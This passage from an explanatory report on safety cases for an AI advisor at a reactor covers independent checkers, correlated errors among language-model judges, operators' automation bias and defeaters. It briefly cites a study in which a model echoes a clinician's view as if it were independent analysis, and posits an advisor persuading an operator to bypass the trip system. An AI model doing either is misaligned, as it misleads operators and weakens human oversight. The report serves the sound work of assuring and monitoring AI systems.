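| Equally good everywhere | 10% | 10% | 0.4 | 10% |
| Weak where the advisor is weak | 5% | 55% | 1.3 | 32.5% |
| Strong where the advisor is weak | 11% | 1% | 0.22 | 5.5% |

An owner should choose a checker more for its performance on the cases the advisor tends to get wrong than for its average performance. A position sensor on the standby pump's inlet valve might be a good choice, because the advisor's documents may not mention that someone has shut the valve, but a simple rule can detect this from the sensor reading.

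Littlewood and Miller showed that using different development methods for the two versions makes joint failure less likely. How much less likely depends on whether different cases are hard for each method. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had language models write formal specifications of programs, either twice in one language or once in each of two deliberately different languages. When both specifications were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time with one language and 21.9% with two. On a second set of problems, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Using two languages helped, but many errors probably came from misunderstanding the task, which can happen in any language.

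Littlewood and Rushby warn that the covariance is usually unknown and hard to estimate. The reactor's owner could group test cases by visible features, such as the number of simultaneous faults, and measure the advisor's and the checker's failure rates in each group. But if some cases within a group are harder than others for both, the calculation will still understate how often they fail together.

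### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid estimating the covariance if one of the two components is very simple. One of them had helped assess the two-part protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The main part ran about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup used hard-wired circuits, simple enough that engineers might reasonably believe it had no design faults.

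Their argument treats the two parts differently. For the complex part, A, it uses the probability p_A of failing on a given occasion. For the simple part, B, it uses the probability p_B that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one occasion on which it would fail. The system fails only if both parts do. If B is perfect, that never happens. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time A fails. This gives

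P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

Suppose the reactor had a simple checker with a 5% chance of being flawed. The bound would be 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 unsafe recommendations reaching the operator per consultation, or 0.2 a year. That figure averages a 95% chance that the checker is perfect and lets nothing through with a 5% chance that it is flawed and, on the pessimistic assumption, lets through all four of the advisor's errors each year.

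A checker is "perfect" here if it never lets through a critical failure, however long it runs, even if it has other defects. A single observed miss therefore disproves perfection. A proof that the checker meets its written specification does not establish perfection, because the specification may be wrong, but it can be a good reason to assign a low probability of imperfection.

The checker in the running example misses 10% of unsafe recommendations, so it is imperfect and doesn't qualify. The owner would need a much simpler one, such as a checker that passes only a few complete responses that engineers have proved safe in every state of the reactor. One such response might be to stop the feed and open the emergency cooling supply. This checker would catch omissions and false reassurance as well as dangerous actions, but it would also block a lot of sound advice. Alternatively, the owner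 could claim perfection for a single hazard, such as advice to bypass the trip system, and use the covariance calculation for everything else.

#### What the bound assumes

Multiplying p_A by p_B requires that the advisor's failure on a particular occasion be independent of whether the checker is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, explain a similar assumption with two urns. One urn contains a ball for every situation the system might meet, colored black if A fails in that situation. The other contains a ball for every program that the developers of B might have written, colored black if the program is faulty. Drawing a black ball from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other. Hard cases don't undermine this independence, because whether the checker is perfect doesn't vary from case to case.

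An assessor's beliefs about the two probabilities can still be linked. If the advisor fails in tests because the engineers misunderstood how the reaction behaves, the assessor should also have less confidence in the checker those engineers wrote. Shared equipment causes a similar problem. Littlewood and Rushby account for both by adding a common-cause allowance to the bound. If a faulty gauge misleads the advisor and the checker together in one consultation in 1,000, the bound doubles to 0.002, or 0.4 unsafe recommendations a year. For well-designed protection systems, they suggest an allowance of one in 100,000, and they point out that it may limit what anyone can claim more than the quality of either part does.

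Littlewood and Povyakalo later relaxed some of these requirements by letting assessors judge each probability separately, without saying how their beliefs about the two are linked. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the advisor's error rate is below 2%, and 90% sure that the checker's probability of imperfection is below 5%. Multiplying the claims gives 0.1%, and adding the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the probability of joint failure is below 0.1%.

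Zhao and colleagues replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so small that the component will probably never fail in its working life. If a quasi-perfect checker fails with probability at most ε, the bound becomes

ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B,

where p_B is now the chance that the checker is not quasi-perfect. With ε at one in 10,000, the reactor's figure rises only from 0.2 to about 0.22 a year. The change matters more for the evidence. In the worst case, even an endless run without failures gives no extra confidence that a checker is perfect, because a tiny failure rate explains the run equally well. Quasi-perfection covers both explanations, so a long record can support it.

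### Language models that err together

An owner who uses a model judge can't plausibly claim it is perfect, so the owner has to consider how its errors covary with the advisor's. If the same cases are hard for both, the judge will approve many of the advisor's mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. A model used to mark other models' answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

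More capable models seem to share more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

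Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, which chose the better of two answers. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the three were worth only 1.4.

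Checking several answers to the same question doesn't solve the problem either. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a verifier's errors on groups of eight answers to the same math problem. The errors were so correlated that eight checks gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The errors clustered most on answers that are hard to parse, such as fractions and square roots.

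#### Whether another provider helps

The evidence conflicts on whether it helps to use a judge from a different company than the advisor. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on one set of questions and 6.6 on the other, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. Hossain and colleagues found no such benefit among leading models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Google models. *RubricRefine* (2026) replaced a judge that used the same model as the generator with one from another company, and the success rate rose only from 85.2% to 86.1%. It tested only one such pairing, in three trials.

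The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Hossain and colleagues measured whether two judges failed on the same items. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that how similar the models are matters more than which company made them. Using a different provider may be worthwhile, but the owner shouldn't treat it as evidence of independence.

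Hossain and colleagues found a larger difference when they paired leading models with much weaker ones, with a correlation of only 0.07 between their errors. A rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that when a leading model is wrong, a leading judge from another company would also be wrong about 48% of the time, and a weak judge about 43%. The weak judge would therefore catch slightly more errors despite being much less accurate, but it would also object to about a third of the leading model's correct answers, compared with 6% for the leading judge.

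A check may work better if it comes from neither the advisor nor its maker. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), AI agents wrote programs with built-in checks, and the programs were then run under changes the agents had not seen. The built-in checks missed 59% of the 111 resulting failures. Monitors that the agents wrote on request missed 30%, and a general monitor missed 3%. In *OperAItor*, a judge running on the advisor's own model prevented hardly any plant stops.

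None of these studies measured advice about cooling faults, so the owner can't rely on their correlations. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which concerns medical images, offers a better way to test a particular judge. It takes answers already known to be wrong, hides which model wrote them, and compares how often a judge accepts its own errors with how often it accepts other models' errors. It also adjusts for judges that accept errors readily whichever model made them. The reactor's engineers could run the same test on unsafe recommendations from the advisor and from other models.

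### False alarms and late alarms

If the reactor's checker wrongly blocked 5% of sound recommendations, it would raise about 9.8 false alarms and 2.7 correct ones a year, so nearly four in five of its alarms would be false. An owner who counted every block as an error would put the advisor's error rate at over 6%, three times the true figure.

A false alarm can also be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on board treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of a fault in the aircraft's data system. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the main instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery attempt. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified.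 It would therefore have counted as perfect, even though a high roll rate was a poor indicator of a data fault.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it does more harm than good. In their simulations, robot arms handled objects, and an alarm stopped the arm and started a new attempt. This saved time if the attempt was going to fail, but a false alarm wasted time. Even for an ideal monitor that detected every failure immediately, the limit was about 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. One real monitor, tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5%, stopped about 7% of successful attempts in new trials. Because it detected failures late and missed some, its limit was only 1.0% with one robot controller and 0.5% with the other.

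Conventional detection scores alone would have made the monitors look useful. They favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons across several monitors and sets of trials, but the researchers did not establish in any of 15 comparisons that acting on the alarms saved time over ignoring them. One monitor did save time in separate trials with a weakened controller, where failures were much more common.

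These limits are based on the consequences of restarting a robot, so they don't apply to a reactor, where a missed error could kill someone, but the same method of calculation does. The reactor's checker catches 2.7 real errors a year. If the owner judges that catching one is worth ten false alarms, the checker breaks even at 27 false alarms a year, or 14% of the 196 sound recommendations. The ratio of ten is an invented judgement, and the owner would have to defend it. Each false alarm withholds good advice during a cooling fault, so the ratio should be lower for faults that leave the operator little time.

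The value of an alarm also depends on when it comes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of the simulation at regular intervals, then restarted it many times from each point to find the last moment at which the attempt still had a reasonable chance of success. In 52 of one controller's 66 failures, no saved moment offered that chance if the arm simply carried on. Adding a short scripted recovery, in which the arm paused and drew back before trying again, raised the number of failures that were recoverable at some point from 14 to 34.

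If the arm could only carry on, every real monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last moment when recovery was possible. The chance of recovery often disappeared early, so in some of the trials even alarms at random times would have been too late about 73% of the time. The late alarms are therefore not clear evidence of a serious fault in the monitors. All the failures were simulated attempts that ran out of time, so the percentages are weak evidence about other equipment.

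The reactor's action checker examines advice before the operator sees it, so the operator never sees the bad advice it blocks. But the check can use up the time needed for a safer response. A monitor that watches the cooling flow can raise its alarm too late. For each serious fault, the engineers should therefore calculate the last moment at which stopping the feed would still prevent a runaway reaction, and count any later alarm as a miss.

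## The operator as a check on the advice

The reactor advisor's safety case assumes that operators reject half of the unsafe recommendations that get past the action checker. Most safety cases for advisors probably need a similar assumption, since a person makes the final decision. But operators consult the advisor when they are unsure what to do, which is also when they are least able to recognise bad advice.

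An operator can reliably check the advice only if there is enough time to examine it before the reaction runs away. The operator also needs information that did not come through the advisor, such as a reading from a second flow meter or a report from a colleague standing beside the pump. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. The operator also needs recent practice at diagnosing cooling faults unaided, and real authority to refuse. Operators will learn to approve the advice if managers question every refusal but no approvals.

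Finally, false alarms have to be rare. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests language models that look for security flaws in software, draws on older research about people and automation. That research distinguishes between relying too much on a system and neglecting a useful one, and false alarms often cause the neglect.

### Automation bias and Bainbridge's argument

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, such as closing the wrong valve because the advisor recommended it, and errors of omission, such as missing a rising temperature because the advisor didn't mention it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained such mistakes by how people divide their attention. An operator with twelve alarms on the screen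 will give less attention to the one the advisor seems to be handling.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Designers also expect the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they don't use. The more reliable the automation is, the less practice the operator has had by the time it fails.

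The same argument applies to advice. On the previous section's most pessimistic estimate, 1.3 unsafe recommendations a year reach the reactor's operators, or about one in every 150 they see. If five crews share the shifts, each crew sees one roughly every four years, after following about 150 sound ones. Operators might also lose the ability to manage without the advisor. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it.

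### An experiment in a simulated control room

In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared four ways of supporting operators at a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23 and analysed the results of 87. The baseline group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. A second group had a system that filtered out less important alarms. A third had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI that identified the fault, warned of its consequences and displayed a shortened procedure.

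Each participant handled three faults. Two were pressure problems in a methanol tank that set off few alarms. In the third, the reactor was at risk of overheating during a flood of alarms, and the participant had to control its temperature for 18 minutes while a field operator made the repair.

The AI group reacted and recovered faster on both tank faults than the group with only on-screen procedures, and had better outcomes on one of them. But its error rate was not significantly different on any of the three faults. During the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. Filtering the alarms seems to have helped more there, since the group with filtered alarms made fewer errors than the baseline group (p = 0.034). That was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, so it is weak evidence by itself, though the group with filtered alarms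 also kept the temperature under control for longer.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares 25 people who had AI support with 23 who did not. The AI used a dynamic influence diagram, a model of the plant's probable states and of the value of each possible action, rather than a language model. Software trained by trial and error then chose exact settings within the range that the diagram recommended. When the experimenters interrupted the task to ask about the state of the plant, the people with AI support showed less awareness of it. Participants' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, so those with AI support may not have noticed the loss.

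Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that operators who work through the ordinary procedure take longer but understand the situation better than those who don't. The weaker understanding is a serious problem for the safety case, because operators need to understand the situation to reject bad advice. The experiment can't show how often they would reject it, since none of the groups received deliberately wrong advice.

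### What people do with wrong advice

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which control-room operators received wrong advice from a language model. The closest trials involve doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could see ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

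The doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is an average over all six cases. If the planted errors had no effect in the three cases without them, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants did, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

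Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave doctors a better chance to resist wrong advice. The 46 dermatology doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. The advice helped overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 17 times (35%).

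The doctors did this in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought that a source supported the wrong answer, and in only 2 of 25 when they did not. A safety case that relies on citations to help operators catch errors should therefore include a test of whether the citations help. The result doesn't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds, because a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support in the source.

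The 35% also covers only decisions in which the doctor started with the right answer. The study's counts imply another 44 decisions in which the doctor and the model were both wrong at first, and the doctor's final answer was wrong in all 44. In total, 61 of the 92 decisions with wrong advice (66%) ended in a wrong answer. Some of those answers may have differed from the model's, so the share of bad advice that doctors followed may be lower. But the 66% may be a better guide to the reactor than the 35%, because an operator who has misread the fault is unlikely to correct wrong advice about it.

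Experience only partly protects operators from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

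One trial suggests the opposite. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worked with an image-reading AI that displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 of those 120 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. These were the AI's own errors, which may have been easier to recognise than errors researchers had planted. The pathologists could also examine the tissue themselves, but Dratsch's radiologists could see the mammograms and still showed automation bias, so access to the evidence is not enough to prevent it.

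#### Whether people learn to distrust a bad advisor

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model. In one condition, the model argued for the wrong answer every time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust this model only 21% of the time, while it persuaded those who did not 48% of the time.

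Feedback also helped in Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which 1,372 people solved puzzles with an optional chatbot that was sometimes wrong by design. In the first experiment, people were 15 points less accurate when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, yet using it made them more confident. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people rejected 42% of faulty advice when given a small cash bonus and immediate feedback, up from 20%.

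Operators get feedback from a reactor because the temperature falls if the advice was good and keeps rising if it was bad. But almost all the advice is good, so operators mostly learn to trust the advisor. A crew that receives one unsafe recommendation in four years can't learn from repeated examples.

Applying these results to a plant also calls for care because the doctors worked on written cases with no patient at risk, and the public solved puzzles. Control-room operators have alarms, rehearsed procedures and colleagues, which could help them notice a mistake, but they also have less time and can't see inside a pipe. The trials make it likely that operators will follow some bad advice, but the harmful rates range from about a tenth to about four-fifths and measure different things. The reactor's figure of one half is therefore a guess until the owner measures it. Misra and colleagues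 acknowledge that their ADMITBench can't show whether people will use advice well in a real control room, and that finding out takes operator studies.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure of an assumption about human response involves the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it should not.

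Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to counter it and carry out a memorised procedure. On that basis, it classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Boeing tested pilots' response in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could make MCAS do this, or the other warnings that failure would cause.

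On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave a false reading just after take-off. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the two sets of instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully corrected all but the last few of these movements, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and survived by switching off the motor that moved the tail surface, but only after MCAS had activated several times.

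On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed in a similar way on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. Shortly before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board, the motor was working again and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The crews on the three flights responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. A panel of international regulators later questioned the assumption in FAA rules that pilots flying manually recognise a problem within one second and act within three, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. The NTSB recommended better methods of validating such assumptions.

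An advisor is less dangerous than MCAS in one respect, because it can't move anything itself. If the operator ignores an instruction to close the wrong valve, the valve stays open. But this doesn't protect against false reassurance, which does harm when the operator does nothing. The reactor's owner could also repeat Boeing's mistake in testing. If engineers show operators wrong recommendations in a quiet classroom and count how many they reject, the count will probably be higher than it would be during a real failure. A real frozen gauge could mislead the advisor and confuse the operator at the same time, while other alarms sound. The test has to reproduce the frozen gauge and everything that follows from it.

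### Blame and better design

Naming the operator as a check also makes the operator what critics call a "liability sink", someone who is blamed for a system's mistakes without having had much power to prevent them. After an accident at the reactor, the company could point to the manual's requirement that operators verify all advice, even if the operator had only 90 seconds and one gauge to do it with. This is unfair, and it also weakens safety, because a company that can blame its operators has less reason to fix the advisor.

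The objection is strong when the manual is the only evidence that the check works. The operator may still deserve some credit, since Chanda's doctors kept their right answer in 31 of 48 decisions when the model's advice contradicted it. The owner can fairly claim the rejection rate that operators achieve in realistic tests, provided they have the same time, information and authority in the control room as in the tests.

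Adding explanations to the advice might raise that rate, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than solving the problem alone. An operator can check a claim such as "Pump B's inlet valve is open, as the green light on its panel shows" in seconds, but not a long account of the reaction chemistry.

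The screen could also show the readings and ask the operator to choose a probable cause before the advice appears. Research on this technique, called cognitive forcing, suggests that it reduces over-reliance, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that it takes effort, which is scarce during a cooling fault. It also does not eliminate over-reliance. Chanda's doctors answered before seeing the model's advice and still gave up more than a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted. The choices should include "Don't know", because *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to mostly wrong advice made people less willing to admit uncertainty, and an uncertain operator may do best to call the supervisor.

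The advisor should give its own answer before it receives the operator's choice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can adopt a clinician's view and present it as independent analysis. If an operator types "I think the filter is blocked" and the advisor replies that it probably is, the operator may mistake the reply for independent confirmation.

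The owner can require independent confirmation for some actions. For example, a field operator could report the position of the standby pump's inlet valve before the operator starts the pump. This would catch advice that would be right only if the plant were in a different state. When the advice is "no action needed", the software could prompt for a reading from a flow meter that the advisor does not use. Each confirmation takes time, so the owner should reserve them for steps where a mistake would be dangerous but a short delay would be safe.

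The owner can also plant unsafe recommendations in simulator exercises and record how many the operators follow, which gives the operators practice. These errors must never appear during a real fault. If operators followed 25 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 36% to 64%, and wider if a few operators supplied most of the answers. Operators who know an exercise contains planted errors will be more suspicious than usual. Making the errors as rare as they are in service, at one in 150, would reduce that suspicion but take 7,500 exercises to collect 50 answers, so the measured rate will probably be somewhat lower than the rate in service.

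### The reactor's accident rate

The accident rate from the advice is the number of unsafe recommendations that reach the operator each year, multiplied by the share that the operator follows and by the trip system's failure probability of 0.01. The previous section gave three possible figures for the number that reach the operator, depending on the checker.

| Checker | Unsafe recommendations reaching the operator per year | Accidents per year if operators follow half | Accidents per year if operators follow 90% | Largest share they could follow within the limit |
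|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak where the advisor is weak | 1.3 | 0.0065 | 0.0117 | 7.7% |
| Fails independently of the advisor | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.0036 | 25% |
| Very simple, with a 5% chance of being flawed | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0018 | 50% |

The limit is 0.001 accidents a year. If operators follow half of the unsafe advice, only the very simple checker meets it, with no margin, and that checker would also block a lot of sound advice. With the checker that is weak where the advisor is weak, the rate is 6.5 times the limit. If operators follow 90% of the unsafe advice, all three versions exceed the limit.

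Even a measured rate of one half could be misleading, because the errors that get past the checker come disproportionately from hard cases. In the pessimistic version, hard cases account for 55% of the advisor's errors but 93% of the errors that the checker misses. Suppose operators follow 10% of the unsafe advice in easy cases and 83% in hard ones. Engineers who tested them on all the advisor's errors would find that they follow half. But operators would follow 78% of the errors that reach them, and the accident rate would be about 0.010 a year. The engineers should therefore plant only errors that the checker has passed.

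With that checker, operators would have to reject more than 92% of unsafe advice to meet the limit, which is a larger share than the doctors rejected in any of the trials with language models. Improving the trip system would be more realistic. If it failed on one demand in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the pessimistic version would give 0.00065 accidents a year when operators follow half of the unsafe advice, and about 0.0012 when they follow 90%.

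## Finding and answering reasons for doubt (defeaters)

The reactor's safety case assumes that operators reject half of the unsafe advice that reaches them, but that figure is so far a guess. It is better for the case's owner to record this objection as a defeater before a hostile reader raises it. A defeater can target a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

### Rebutting and undercutting

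The American philosopher John Pollock, who wrote about defeaters from the 1960s onwards, distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true. Suppose an operator concludes from a gauge that cooling water is flowing. A colleague who has just found the pump stopped rebuts that conclusion, while one who reports that the gauge has been stuck since Tuesday undercuts it.

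Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because the evidence itself looks good. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a test oracle, the means by which engineers decide whether a test result is correct. The engineers have validated the oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the validation has no bearing on the new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. With e for the evidence and c for the claim, one measure of the weight of evidence is

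(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against the claim. In most cases they would have engineers ask the question informally, without numbers.

### Eliminative argumentation

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed that a scientist could establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein turned this idea into a method for safety cases called eliminative argumentation. Engineers list reasons why the system might be unsafe and try to eliminate each one, rather than collecting support for the claim that it is safe.

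*Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) sorts doubts into three kinds. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim, as when "the valve will open" is met with "unless the valve is stuck". An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, as when "all tests pass" is met with "but the system tested is not the one deployed". An undercutting defeater attacks the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" more broadly, to cover weak evidence as well.

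Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, keeps the ordinary positive argument and uses defeaters to attack it. They compare defeaters to hazards and say that engineers should search an argument for defeaters as systematically as they search a plant for hazards, and should record both.

### From a doubt to a decision

A doubt can start as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here". Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe what happens next. Someone sharpens the doubt into a claim, attaches it to the part of the case it attacks, and builds an argument for it with evidence, just as for any other claim. The engineers then have three options:

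- **Refute it.** They show that the defeater is false, often by aiming a second defeater at part of the argument for the first.
- **Change something.** If the defeater is true, they alter the system or the argument until it no longer applies.
- **Accept it.** If the risk is small enough, they record the defeater as a residual doubt, with an assessment of how likely it is to matter and how much harm it could do.

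Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with an electrician who has installed a new light. The argument that the light is OK rests on checks of the bulb, the switch and the wiring. One defeater is that these checks are not enough, because any of the parts might work now and fail soon. Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED answers this doubt for the bulb, but the defeater still stands because the switch or the wiring could fail soon. The electrician therefore has to revise the case to cover how long the light will last.

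The engineers keep answered defeaters in the case as commentary, so that an assessor with the same doubt can find the answer. They also have to add up the residual doubts, because ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks software might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

### What one undefeated defeater does

In Assurance 2.0, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. When someone attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case, become unsupported, even before anyone has investigated. They stay unsupported until the engineers refute the defeater, make a change that removes it or accept it as a residual doubt.

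If a defeater is true, the claim it challenges normally becomes unsupported rather than false, because a claim can be true even when the argument for it fails. For example, the standby pump may still work even if its start-up tests turn out to be for a different pump. The exception is an "exact" defeater, which states the precise opposite of a claim. If an exact defeater is true, the claim is false, but the higher claims it supports become only unsupported, since there may be another way to establish them.

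This is different from deducting points. The reactor's top claim rests on ten parts: four sub-claims for each of the first two hazards, one for the third, and the side condition that the hazard list is complete. An assessor who marked each part out of ten, giving zero to both sub-claims about operators and full marks to the rest, would still award the case 80 out of 100. But the accident rate is a product, and one of its factors, the share of bad advice that operators follow, would still be unknown because even excellent tests of the trip system don't measure it.

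The rule is strict, since even a foolish doubt blocks the top claim until someone answers it. Foolish doubts should be quick to refute, though, and a person still has to judge whether a defeater bears on the claim. Goal Structuring Notation is less strict. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a refuted claim is marked with a large X, and experts judge how much of the rest of the argument it affects. In Assurance 2.0, numerical confidence strictly applies only when no defeaters remain open.

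### Five defeaters at the reactor

| Defeater | What it attacks | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The test cases came from the same documents that the advisor consults | The evidence that 2% of recommendations are unsafe | Undercutting |
| The action checker reads the same faulty sensor as the advisor | The evidence that the checker misses only 10% of unsafe recommendations | Undercutting |
| The advisor may persuade an operator to bypass the trip system | The sub-claim that no operator can do this, and the trip system's failure rate of 1 in 100 | Rebuts the first, undercuts the second |
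| The hazard list omits start-up | The side condition that the list is complete | Rebutting |
| Operators stop checking after months of good advice | The evidence that they reject half of the unsafe advice | Undercutting |

#### The test cases

Suppose the engineers wrote all 149 test faults from the plant's troubleshooting manual, which the advisor searches every time it answers. If the advisor gives unsafe advice on 0.1% of the faults in the manual, it has an 86% chance of passing all 149 tests. That chance is the same whether it fails on 0.5% or 5% of the plant's real faults, because the extra failures are on faults that the manual leaves out. The clean record therefore has a weight of zero by the measure above.

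If the cases had been a fair sample of real faults, the 0.5% advisor would have passed 47% of the time and the 5% advisor about once in 2,000 attempts. The weight of a clean record would have been 0.998. More cases from the manual would not help, so the owner needs cases from another source, such as a silent trial on real faults or incident reports from similar plants. In this example, the owner runs the silent trial, the advisor passes, and the defeater no longer applies.

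#### The shared sensor

If the only flow meter freezes at a normal reading, the advisor may report that the flow has recovered, and the checker will not catch the error. The engineers measured the checker's 10% miss rate with working instruments, so it does not cover this case. The owner gives the checker a second flow meter of a different type, which the advisor does not read.

This raises a second doubt, because one mistake could affect both meters if the same technician calibrates them on the same morning. The owner therefore assigns the two calibrations to different people in different months, and estimates that faulty readings from both meters will still mislead the advisor and the checker in one consultation in 100,000. At 200 consultations a year, that lets through 0.002 unsafe recommendations a year. Even if operators follow all of them and the trip system fails once in 100 demands,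 they would cause 0.00002 accidents a year, a fiftieth of the tolerable rate. The owner records the remaining risk as a residual doubt, and a hostile reader would be right to ask for evidence for the one in 100,000 estimate.

#### The bypassed trip

The third defeater is the most damaging. Suppose one in 20 of the unsafe recommendations that operators follow leads them to bypass the trip system. The chance that the trip system fails to act is then

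0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

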